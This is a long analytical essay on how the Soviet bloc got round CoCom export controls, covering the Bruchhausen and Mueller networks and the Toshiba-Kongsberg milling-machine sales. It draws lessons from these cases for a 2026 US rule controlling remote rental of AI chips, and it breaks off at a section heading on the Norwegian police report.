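# What past evasion of dual-use export controls teaches about controlling remote access to AI compute

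## What export controls are, and why a rented computer can escape them

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Some cover weapons. Others cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a milling machine that shapes propellers for ferries can also shape them for submarines. In the United States, dual-use controls are based mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. Western governments have had peacetime controls of this kind since the late 1940s, and foreign buyers have found ways around them for about as long.

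Most of that history concerns objects that someone had to ship or fly. An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chip is such an object, but a customer can also use one without receiving it, by connecting over a network to a machine that someone else owns or operates. This is rented compute, and in November 2026 BIS issued a rule to control some of it. The rule's prospects depend partly on what earlier controls achieved against determined buyers, and partly on whether renting a computer is enough like buying one for the old methods to work.

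### From the control list to the penalty

To find out whether a sale needs a licence, an exporter has to establish what the product is, where it is going, who will use it, and for what purpose. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers* (2015) sets out the steps.

Whether an export needs a licence depends first on the product. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a classification number, a technical description and one or more reasons for control, such as national security. Numerical thresholds often determine whether a product falls under an entry. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The chip is controlled if its TPP reaches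 the threshold in the entry. Many everyday consumer and industrial goods are not on the list and usually need no licence.

Next the exporter looks up the destination in the Commerce Country Chart, a table of countries and reasons for control. An X in the cell for that country and reason means the sale needs a licence, unless it fits one of the standing exemptions that BIS calls license exceptions.

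A sale can pass both tests and still need a licence because of the buyer or the purpose. These requirements are called end-use controls, and they apply wherever the item goes. BIS publishes an Entity List of companies and organisations for which, in most cases, every item under US jurisdiction needs a licence, including goods that no entry on the control list describes. Whether a sale needs a licence because of its purpose often depends on what the seller knows. BIS (2009) noted in a letter on cloud computing that the regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true. A seller with strong reason to suspect that an item is for a missile programme therefore cannot use the buyer's silence about missiles as a defence.

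When a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies and declares the end user and the end use. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with licence conditions, which are duties the licence imposes. These can be demanding. Under a January 2026 US rule (Federal Register, 2026), the recipient of certain AI chips must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to establish who each customer is and who owns or controls it. An outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or one of five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is located there.

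Violators can face civil penalties, and BIS can also cut them off from US exports altogether. For a foreign manufacturer that depends on American parts, losing those exports may well be the greater threat.

Nearly all of this relies on what buyers and sellers declare. The licensing officer sees a form with the buyer's description of itself, passed on by a seller who wants the sale. The most direct check is post-shipment verification, an official visit to see whether an exported item is where the exporter said it would be.

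### The events that trigger a control

These duties apply to particular events. BIS defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. Giving a foreigner technology or source code inside the United States also counts. A re-export is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, so a Malaysian dealer who sends American chips on to China re-exports them. If the dealer instead sells them to a firm in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer, which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines as a change in an item's "end use or end user" within the same foreign country.

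An item made in the United States stays under the regulations however many times it changes hands, according to the 2015 guidance. A US-made chip in a rack in Kuala Lumpur is therefore still under US jurisdiction, but a licence requirement applies to it only if one of these events takes place.

### A chip in Malaysia

AI chips are processors that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Thousands of them are housed together in data centres, which supply power, cooling and network connections, and cloud providers rent them out. Their heaviest use is training, which produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a large set of examples. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developer doesn't need to own the chips or be in the same country as them.

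The United States has restricted these chips since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the ability of companies headquartered in China to obtain computing power for frontier AI models (the most capable ones), whether for military or civilian purposes. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) points to more specific fears about hacking and the design of biological weapons. The strictest rules concern the more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The regulations place these countries in Country Group D:5, so they are called "D:5 countries".

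Suppose that in early 2026 an American firm sells 1,000 advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned data-centre company in Malaysia that has no connection to any weapons programme. BIS was not then enforcing any licence requirement for Malaysia as a destination, so the sale is lawful. A company headquartered in Shanghai, which would have needed a licence to buy the chips, then rents all 1,000 from the Malaysian firm for three months, trains a model on them and downloads it.

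The American firm's shipment to the Malaysian one was an export, but there was no re-export because the chips never left Malaysia. The rental itself also fell outside the regulations, on the reading BIS had held since 2009. A company had asked about customers who run their own programs on someone else's machines, and BIS answered that providing computational capacity was a service outside the rules, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS said the provider therefore had no duty to ask about the customer's nationality. By BIS's reasoning, the provider did not export the model sent back to Shanghai either, because the user, who benefits from the results, is the one sending them abroad.

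A licence would have been needed if the Shanghai company had tried to buy the same chips for its own subsidiary in Malaysia. Since November 2023, the sale of advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country has needed a licence even when the buyer is somewhere else, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the company could rent the machine in Malaysia for as long as it liked.

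This reading is weakest on in-country transfers, whose definition depends on a change of use or user, not on movement. In ordinary English, a company that runs its programs on a chip for three months is using it. BIS had looked instead at what the provider sent to the customer, and found that it sent nothing. Under the November 2026 rule, however, a data centre that switches to supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries can now need a licence for the change of use alone.

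Licence conditions can bar remote users by name or by country, as the rule of January 2026 shows. But they could not have done so in the Malaysian case, because the sale had no licence to attach them to.

Renting was always subject to some limits. The 2009 letter warned that an American provider still needed permission for any service that it knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In 2025 BIS added a warning about AI. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries, and could therefore trigger the existing end-use controls. A commercial developer with no known military customer fell outside both warnings, or could at least argue that it did.

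### Evasion and avoidance

Evasion means obtaining a controlled item, or its use, by breaking the rules, usually through false statements or hidden buyers. Avoidance means obtaining the same benefit in a way the rules do not forbid. A manufacturer that redesigns a chip so that its TPP falls just under the threshold is avoiding the control. A dealer who declares a university as the end user and delivers to an arsenal is evading it. This kind of evasion is called diversion, which means moving an item from its declared buyer, place or use to a forbidden one.

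In the best-known case of evasion, in the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with advanced milling equipment that helped its navy build quieter submarines. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which Western allies and Japan restricted sales to communist countries until 1994. Marks (2023) recalls in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that angry members of Congress took hammers to Toshiba radios on the Capitol steps. Because the rules already prohibited the sale, better intelligence, a more suspicious licensing officer or a stiffer penalty might each have prevented it.

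None of those would have helped with the chips in Malaysia. An inspector who visited the data centre would have found all 1,000 in their racks at the declared address, held by the declared buyer. The customer could have signed up under its own name. According to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls before November 2026 did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence. A bigger enforcement budget does not help where the rules permit the conduct.

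"Largely avoidance" is still the safer description, and not only because of the weapons limits. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. BIS may still argue that some of those arrangements were always unlawful. Other rentals may have involved chips that a hidden buyer obtained by false statements, which is evasion regardless of how the chips were later used. But lawmakers and officials in Washington mostly treated the problem as a gap in the law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS express authority over the use of an item through a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located". BIS (2026) said its own rule in November would bring remote access into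 line with the existing controls on physical shipment, which suggests that the two were not already aligned.

Only a change in the rules can close an avoidance route, but the change also imposes new duties on providers and customers who have done nothing wrong. Anyone who continues the newly prohibited activity becomes an evader, with a reason to hide. The Shanghai company had nothing to conceal under the old reading of the rules, but now it might rent through a shell company in Singapore or split its work among several providers, and the government has to find it. The rental problem then starts to resemble the older problem of smugglers and front companies, and the record of what worked against them becomes relevant.

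### How to judge an enforcement method

We can compare cases by asking whether the method found violations, whether it stopped or delayed the acquisition, and what it cost. People often say only that an export control "worked" or "failed," without saying at what.

An export control can succeed at detection but fail at delay, or the reverse. An investigation may expose a sale years after the machine has started work, too late to delay its use. A refused licence may hold up a purchase for years without uncovering any wrongdoing. Detection is hard to measure because nobody can count undetected violations. If cases double in a year, cheating may have doubled, or inspectors may have become better at finding it. Delay is hard to measure because it depends on when the buyer would otherwise have got the item, and whether a substitute was on sale elsewhere.

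Cost here means the burden of the method itself: officials' time, lost or delayed sales for lawful exporters, paperwork for harmless customers, and quarrels with allies. It does not include the harm from violations that get through. Marks cites an estimate that the Toshiba affair could have cost the US Defense Department as much as $8 billion, for new ways of tracking the quieter submarines. Harm on that scale may justify a costly method, but only one that would have caught or blocked the sale.

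A larger question is whether denying technology to a rival changes the balance of power. Marks holds that export controls were critical to the West's victory in the Cold War, and offers as evidence how dated Russian society looked to visitors after 1989. The observation is fair, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion, because the Soviet economy also had troubles that export controls didn't cause. Marks himself grants that the communist countries' chosen isolation from Western trade made the controls far easier to run. A control could delay every machine on its list without changing the balance of power between two states. Licence files, court records and intelligence reports can sometimes settle the smaller question of whether a particular computer or machine tool arrived late, and which method delayed it.

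## How CoCom worked and how the Soviet bloc got round it, 1949–1985

CoCom, whose rules Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg broke, was set up in 1949. Delegates from its member governments met regularly in Paris, but no treaty bound them. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), CoCom remained a "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

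### Common lists, national policing

CoCom's members agreed on lists of controlled items, which covered weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. A French company that wanted to sell a listed machine to a Soviet factory, for example, applied to the French government for a licence. If French officials favoured the sale, they had to ask CoCom for an exception, arguing that the machine no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use. Any member could veto the request, and as Marks notes, the United States used its veto most.

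The rest was up to each government, which issued its own licences, ran its own customs service and prosecuted its own exporters. CoCom had no inspectors or courts and could not fine anyone. A member that ignored a decision risked a quarrel with the others, and Lind and Mastanduno say some members did ignore CoCom.

More often they asked for exceptions, which ran into the thousands each year during the 1970s, when East-West tensions eased. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings. The machines probably helped improve the guidance of Soviet missiles. The sale was neither evasion nor avoidance, because the company had permission.

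Sales between members needed a separate safeguard, based on two documents, because a West German company could otherwise buy an American machine and send it on to Moscow. The German buyer first applied to its own government for an import certificate, promising to bring the machine into West Germany and not to re-export it without permission. The buyer sent the certificate to the American seller, who submitted it with the application for an export licence. If the American authorities wanted proof that the machine had arrived, the buyer obtained a delivery verification from German customs, which the seller passed to the licensing office. A missing verification gave officials a reason to investigate.

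This was an easy way to involve a second government in policing the sale. But a delivery verification gave no evidence of where the machine was a month later. The procedure also began with a licence application, so it could not catch smugglers who never applied.

### The Bruchhausen network

From 1977 to 1980, the West German electronics engineer Werner Bruchhausen used his companies to buy equipment for making and testing computer chips in the United States and smuggle it to the Soviet Union. *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982), the record of five days of hearings by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the most detailed account.

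Bruchhausen's associates in California, Anatoli Maluta and Sabina Dorn Tittel, ordered from manufacturers as ordinary American customers. A sale inside the United States needed no export licence and therefore no import certificate. Companies with different names then shipped the goods abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *West German ‘Techno Bandit’ Did ‘Tremendous Harm,’ Prosecutor Says* reports that the prosecutor at Bruchhausen's trial alleged that one company bought equipment and another, in the same office, exported it under false declarations of contents, value and destination. The goods went through Switzerland, Austria or West Germany to the Soviet Union.

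Maluta also had to deceive the manufacturers. He told Fairchild, which made machines for testing memory chips, that his company built perimeter alarms for air forces and nuclear plants. He said security was so strict that Fairchild's staff could not come in to install or repair anything. He told other suppliers that their equipment was for Fort Huachuca, an Army base in Arizona. When Robert Rice, a Commerce Department agent, called the base in March 1980, an officer there found no record of any contract with Maluta or his company.

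The government had received warnings long before that call. Two anonymous letters about the network reached the American consulate in Düsseldorf in 1977 and 1978. The State Department translated them and sent them to the Commerce Department's Compliance Division, which opened no investigation. In April 1979 the manufacturer Perkin-Elmer reported a suspicious order for a machine worth more than $150,000, having heard that the Soviets were offering several million dollars for one. A Commerce agent visited Maluta and asked whether he knew that the machine needed an export licence and a West German import certificate. Maluta said he knew little about export rules. He cancelled the order, but the network carried on for another year.

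Fairchild grew suspicious too, and held up deliveries while it asked the FBI and defence intelligence about Maluta. They reported no reason to refuse him. He was an American citizen and an Air Force veteran who had held a security clearance, but the check had not established what he was doing with the machines. A Fairchild sales manager recommended resuming deliveries.

Rice took the case to federal prosecutors, and the Customs Service eventually assigned about 15 agents to it. The agents replaced the contents of one shipment to Moscow with sand, and Customs paid for the new crates and air freight because the Compliance Division would not.

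Searchers in Düsseldorf found an August 1979 contract to supply one Fairchild memory tester to Moscow for $1.5 million. That same month, Maluta had ordered eight testers from the same product line for just over $1.3 million. If the machines were comparable, the Soviet Union was paying about nine times the American price. The controls had made the equipment much more expensive but had not kept it out.

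Senate investigators valued the diverted technology at about $10 million, while prosecutors put it at more than $6 million. Maluta and Tittel received prison sentences in 1981. British authorities arrested Bruchhausen in 1985 and later extradited him. By the time an American judge sentenced him to 15 years, the equipment had been in the Soviet Union for years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc*, he told the court that he had only used the same "loopholes" as large American companies. Using loopholes would have been avoidance, but the false export declarations made it evasion.

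The Compliance Division was badly short of staff. It had about eight investigators in Washington and three in New York. It had only five or six inspectors for the whole country, nearly all of them at one New York airport. In fiscal year 1981 the inspectors looked at about 230,000 of some nine million export declarations, or less than 3 percent.

More inspectors might not have helped much. Lawrence Brady, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, testified that none of the major cases had started with inspecting crates at ports. He was defending his department's role against that of Customs, which did most of the port inspections. Still, the Bruchhausen case supports his claim, since the useful warnings came from an informer and from suppliers.

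Lara Baker, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who studied the network's invoices, suggested using suppliers more deliberately. The network had bought production equipment in 1978–79 and then mainly test equipment, and some of the machines would soon need spare parts. Officials could therefore predict the next orders and ask the few companies that made those items to report unfamiliar customers. Baker said the Energy Department had once done this when it expected a country to seek equipment useful for a nuclear programme. The suppliers cooperated, and the warning came in time to prevent the sale. This is a single example from a witness who favoured the method.

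### Through neutral countries

Richard Mueller, another West German dealer, worked on a larger scale. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) says he once had more than 75 companies in six countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials usually made agreements with dealers like him in Moscow, where Western investigators could not follow. They left the buying and shipping to the dealer and paid by letter of credit, so they ran almost no legal risk.

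In late 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers, made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation and useful for designing chips. His dummy companies in South Africa and West Germany were the declared buyers. This time Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment on the way, though enforcement depended on help from Sweden, a neutral country that did not belong to CoCom.

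Neutral countries did not always have a law to enforce. In the summer of 1986, two shipments of specialised computers and related equipment, worth about $11 million, went through Austria to East Germany. American officials thought the goods had probably gone on to the Soviet Union, but said that nobody had broken any law (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986). This was avoidance, like the chip rental in Malaysia. The remedy was for neutral governments to adopt their own controls, which Washington was trying to persuade them to do.

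### What the 1985 report measured

The 1985 report on Soviet acquisitions was an attempt to measure the whole effort. It named no author, and its official originator was the Pentagon. But Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that it came from his agency, telling the recipient, "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

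The report describes two Soviet programmes. In the first, the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, sought documents and single pieces of equipment for designers to study and copy. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for this, which the report equates to $1.4 billion. Each year it obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents, some 90 percent of them unclassified. Soviet and East European intelligence services met 60 to 70 percent of the requests fulfilled. Export licensing could do little to stop spies from photographing documents or engineers from reading public databases.

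The other programme, which dealers such as Mueller supplied, bought equipment in quantity for use in factories. Over roughly a decade it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, some of them export-controlled. The United States had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions. Most diversions went through Europe, and nearly half of those detected involved computers or microelectronics. According to the report, the equipment this programme obtained was largely responsible for cutting the West's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985.

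It also says that the Soviet Union fully or partly met only about a third of the Commission's requests each year, and takes this as evidence that Western controls and counterintelligence were having an effect. That may well be right, but some requests could have failed for other reasons, such as cost, and the unmet ones remained targets for later years.

The agencies that produced these figures had reason to exaggerate them, because a larger Soviet threat strengthened the case for the Pentagon's export policy and the CIA's work on technology transfer. The report itself calls for stricter controls. Many of the numbers came from Soviet evaluations, whose writers also had reasons to exaggerate. The report concedes that Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings from foreign technology, but still judges the estimates conservative. Its counts of machines and documents are probably more reliable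 than its estimates of how much time or money they saved.

### Growing lists, leaks and quarrels

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow and enforcement weakens, the target still gets much of the technology, and allies quarrel.

They argue that control lists grow because civilian and military technology overlap, crises create pressure to punish an adversary, and politicians gain by exposing gaps. In the late 1970s the US Defense Department listed 15 broad areas of critical technology, emphasising design and manufacturing know-how. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to tighten restrictions on personal computers, even common commercial ones. A longer list gives officials more licence applications to process and causes allied companies to lose more sales, which they resent.

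Political commitment seems to have mattered at least as much as the length of the embargo list. Lind and Mastanduno say that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, after its members had settled on a narrow embargo. But enforcement got worse in the 1970s, even though Marks describes American controls as loosening during that decade. Brady told the Senate that compliance had been weak in the 1970s because the government had not considered it very important.

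The Bruchhausen and Mueller cases support them on access, but a control that leaks can still cause delay. Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded that the embargo "probably" slowed Soviet military development. They also cite Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort. In 1978 he estimated that controls on electronics were partly responsible for an American lead of two to five years, though he was assessing his own programme.

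The allies' worst quarrel followed Poland's declaration of martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions and applied them to European companies with contracts for a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. They angered the governments whose customs officers and prosecutors Washington relied on to enforce CoCom's rules.

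### Could the Soviet economy use what it obtained?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union's own economy held it back more than CoCom did. Factory managers risked missing their production quotas if they installed unfamiliar equipment. Competition did not force them to innovate, and new methods spread slowly between industries. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production plant, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

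American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets gained more from copying. A secret estimate from 1983, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, called the assimilation of Western technology a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers. The 1985 report agreed, and said that documents on an American fighter's radar had saved the Soviets about five years in developing their own. But it blamed poor incentives and rigid bureaucracy for the Soviet Union's continuing dependence on the West. The two sides agree that the Soviets could copy a good deal but struggled to innovate, and differ mainly on how much the copying was worth.

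*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compares the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989 with changes in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It estimates that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If the actual ratio had been 40 percent, for example, it would have been about 35 percent without the spying.

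That is a substantial gain, and it counts against the strongest version of Lind and Mastanduno's claim, that a planned economy could not absorb foreign technology. It does not count against the weaker version, that the Soviet bloc could not catch up by these means. The evidence is a limited test of their argument because it concerns East Germany rather than the Soviet Union, and secret information rather than smuggled machines. It also measures productivity, which may be a poor guide to military benefit.

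In the same study, most of the gains came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, so the total volume of leaks is a poor measure of the damage. The gains were larger in industries already close to the West German technological frontier. A more advanced rival may therefore get more out of each leak.

### Why China is a harder target

China is such a rival in many industries. Lind and Mastanduno point out that its companies compete in world markets and have repeatedly taken up foreign technology and improved on it. China now supplies about 80 percent of the world's exports of solar cells and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that export controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation by forcing companies to manage with less. That is hard to establish, because nobody knows what the same companies would have done with unrestricted chips.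 The controls do put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. One expert Lind and Mastanduno quote estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of the weaker chips then available to it to match 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

Trade also makes cooperation between allies harder. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Governments also have no equivalent of CoCom through which to adopt the same controls at the same time. When the United States announced restrictions on chipmaking equipment before its partners did, Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile.

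Renting chips removes much of the remaining difficulty of putting controlled technology to use. A Soviet factory with a smuggled machine had to install it without the manufacturer's engineers, train people to run it and find spare parts. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia still needs skilled AI developers, but the data centre's owner keeps the machines running.

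## The Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sales, 1974–1988

In 1983 and 1984, Toshiba Machine delivered eight large milling machines to the Soviet Union's Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied computer controllers for the four biggest. Both companies also sent engineers to the shipyard to set up the equipment. The Japanese and Norwegian governments had licensed the exports on the understanding that the equipment was much simpler than it was.

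### Propellers and axes

Navies look for submarines mainly by listening, so a quiet submarine is hard to find. Wicken's 1988 study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, lists three sources of noise: the machinery, the water the hull pushes aside, and the propeller.

A propeller makes two kinds of sound (Wrubel, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, 1989). The turning blades change the water pressure, and at high enough speed this creates bubbles that collapse noisily, a process called cavitation. The blades also produce a tone as they cut through the uneven wake behind the fins and other parts that stick out from the hull. Blade shape affects both sounds. Skewed blades, which sweep back in a curve, work better in the wake and let the propeller turn more slowly.

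A skewed blade is twisted, and its surface curves in several directions at once. A foundry casts the propeller roughly to shape, and then a milling machine or a worker with hand tools removes the surplus metal. In a numerically controlled machine, a controller moves the cutter automatically. Each independent direction of movement or rotation is called an axis. Two axes together let the cutter follow a curve in a plane, while five let it move in three dimensions and tilt as it goes to match the slope of the blade. Toshiba Machine's MBP-110 could coordinate nine axes. It was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could shape propellers up to 11 metres across.

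The main benefit of such a machine was speed. Wicken reports that American manufacturers still did much of the work on submarine propellers by hand. Experts in Norway and the United States apparently agreed that Soviet workers could also make good quiet propellers by hand, but not enough of them.

Under CoCom's rules, a controller sold to the Soviet bloc could not coordinate more than two axes at once or be a programmable computer. Governments could make exceptions for three axes if the exporter applied.

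### The sale

Toshiba Machine had once lost business by obeying these rules. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* summarises an investigation that the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, commissioned from a New York law firm. In the mid-1970s Toshiba Machine refused a Soviet order for advanced milling machines, and a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently filled it. When Soviet officials hinted at another order in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told its export manager to do whatever was needed to win it.

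The buyer was Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, which brought in Toshiba Machine. Export officials were already scrutinising Wako Koeki, partly because it traded with Vietnam, so the contract went through C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual export agent. C. Itoh seems not to have known about the deception, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*.

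The Soviet side insisted on controllers from Kongsberg. Wicken could not establish why, but Kongsberg had recently won a large Soviet order for a factory in Volgodonsk that made equipment for nuclear power stations. Kongsberg's data division, which made the controllers, had rarely made a profit and was under threat of closure. Bernard Green, the British sales manager who signed the licence applications, later said that Kongsberg would not have got the order if it had followed CoCom's rules. Norway's security police had warned long before the case that Soviet buyers looked for companies in financial trouble.

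Wrubel counts five contracts, all from 1981. In the first, C. Itoh agreed to supply Tekmashimport with four milling machines, plus service and spare parts for five years. Kongsberg made its own sale and service agreement with Tekmashimport, and agreed to supply Toshiba Machine with the controllers. The other two paid Wako Koeki for arranging the deal. The machines cost about $17 million, and Kongsberg's contract was worth about $2 million. Kongsberg also supplied software for designing and making propellers.

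In May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry for permission to export a model called the TDP 70/110. The application described it as a two-axis machine that would help improve an electricity utility in Leningrad. The model did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but the ministry's inspectors did not question the application.

Kongsberg could use a real product name, the NC2000, in its export applications. It had developed the NC2000 as a restricted version of its main controller, for sale to the Soviet bloc. In August 1977 it sent the Norwegian Trade Ministry a list of its products, with a note that the embargo did not cover the NC2000. Its later applications referred to the list without saying how many axes each unit could control. For the Leningrad order, Kongsberg declared the permitted version but supplied one that could coordinate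 nine axes.

Toshiba Machine also hid the sale from most of its staff. When Soviet visitors came, engineers showed them only the machines' simple functions during working hours and the rest after everyone else had gone home. The company split the income from one shipment between two half-yearly accounts to make the jump in sales less noticeable. Before shipping the four large machines, it altered them to a lower specification, and Kongsberg employees converted them back in Leningrad. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), two of them were in place by December 1983.

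By then Toshiba Machine had a second order, agreed in April 1983, to supply four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, this time without Kongsberg. It told the ministry they were drilling machines. All four were working by late 1984. American officials came to believe that the Soviets made submarine propellers on the smaller machines and used the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers.

### Five years of service

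The service agreement gave both governments chances to discover the fraud after the machines had left. Over eighteen months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install the first four machines. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Because the machines had arrived in reduced form, the shipyard needed this help to get what it had paid for.

Neither government seems to have used these visits to check how the machines were being used. A licence condition could have required the sellers to report where their engineers worked and what the machines were making. The managers who planned the fraud would no doubt have lied in these reports, as they later did to investigators. But they would have had to keep lying for years, and they would have needed help from engineers who had been inside the shipyard and knew it was not a power station. Refusing permission for the visits might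 have been more effective, at least until Soviet engineers learned to convert the machines themselves.

When Japanese police made arrests in 1987, a three-year time limit already prevented charges over the sale of the machines, so prosecutors brought charges over the parts and software supplied afterward. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives on those charges in March 1988. Norway ended Kongsberg's support for the equipment in 1987, but by then the shipyard had been using some of the machines for about three years.

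### An informer, and then a year of denials

Accounts differ on how the West found out about the sale. In one, the source was Hitori Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, who had lost his job. He allegedly threatened to reveal the sale unless Toshiba paid him, and when it refused, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. He said he wanted to protect Japan and the free world, according to a newspaper headline listed in the Congressional Record index entry *Toshiba Corp* (1987). Pentagon officials said instead that they had worked it out from a series of clues. King's College London mentions one of them, that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

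Both accounts may be partly true, since the letter could have been one of the clues. The timing fits, because *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a retrospective by an unnamed CIA officer, dates the first intelligence on the machine tools to early or mid-1986, after Kumagai wrote his letter. No licensing officer or customs inspector found anything in either account. Even the earliest warning came about two years after the first machines were in place.

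The warning did not lead to quick action either. Japan's trade ministry looked into Kumagai's allegations in early 1986, but Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story, and employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. When the United States raised the matter that year, Japan denied the allegations. In December Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, took more complete intelligence to Tokyo, but the Japanese government rejected his case as well, relying on information supplied by Toshiba.

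American officials then presented their evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris in January 1987. Norway at first responded much as Japan had. Its Trade Ministry reviewed Kongsberg's licence applications and found nothing wrong in the company's own papers. But Norwegian police searched Kongsberg's archives in March and within weeks could confirm the American account.

Japan took longer to acknowledge the violations. On 20 March the Washington Times published the story, which Wicken thinks probably came from the Pentagon's export control office. Officials there were fighting proposals in Congress to relax American controls and wanted an example of what could go wrong. Under public pressure, the Japanese ministry questioned Toshiba Machine again and received more false statements, stamped with the company president's seal. About a month later, the police seized company documents and employees'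 diaries. They questioned one employee for 22 days. Admissions soon followed, and by July the Japanese government had acknowledged the violations.

The informer and the intelligence agencies identified the sale, but proving it took police powers. Publicity seems to have persuaded Japan to use those powers, but it also badly strained relations between the allies. Congress spent more than a year debating sanctions against the companies, and the Reagan administration opposed them.

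### Intelligence and proof

The CIA officer's retrospective describes how hard it was to act on evidence that would not have satisfied a court. One senior Defense Department official insisted that he knew Kongsberg and that the company was clean, until the agency's evidence changed his mind. Another told the CIA to publish and brief only what it could prove in court. The officer thought this confused two standards, because intelligence agencies would often have strong evidence of a violation that they could not prove to a judge.

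A second set of allegations illustrates the problem better than the milling machines do. In August 1987 the CIA told White House and State Department officials that it had new evidence, strong but not conclusive, that Toshiba Corporation itself had been transferring microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Congressional sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* said Toshiba had sold Czechoslovakia a complete chip factory in 1979, in a deal of doubtful legality, and had illegally sold East Germany a more advanced assembly line in 1986.

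Japan investigated and denied any wrongdoing. Officials at an interagency meeting in Washington then disagreed about the evidence. One told the CIA officer that General Colin Powell, a senior White House security official, had left unconvinced and worried about how weak the evidence was. Another said that the United States had sent troops into countries on less evidence. Unlike in the milling machine case, no police search settled the matter.

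The officer also explains why the public figures on the milling machines should be treated with caution. Many Defense Department officials used and leaked the CIA's information to argue for much more spending on submarines and submarine detection. State Department officials used it to press Japan for stricter controls, and some members of Congress used it in the dispute over Japan's trade surplus. When the State Department decided that the evidence no longer helped its case, officials who had asked the CIA to bypass normal review began to insist on a slower process.

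### The Norwegian police report

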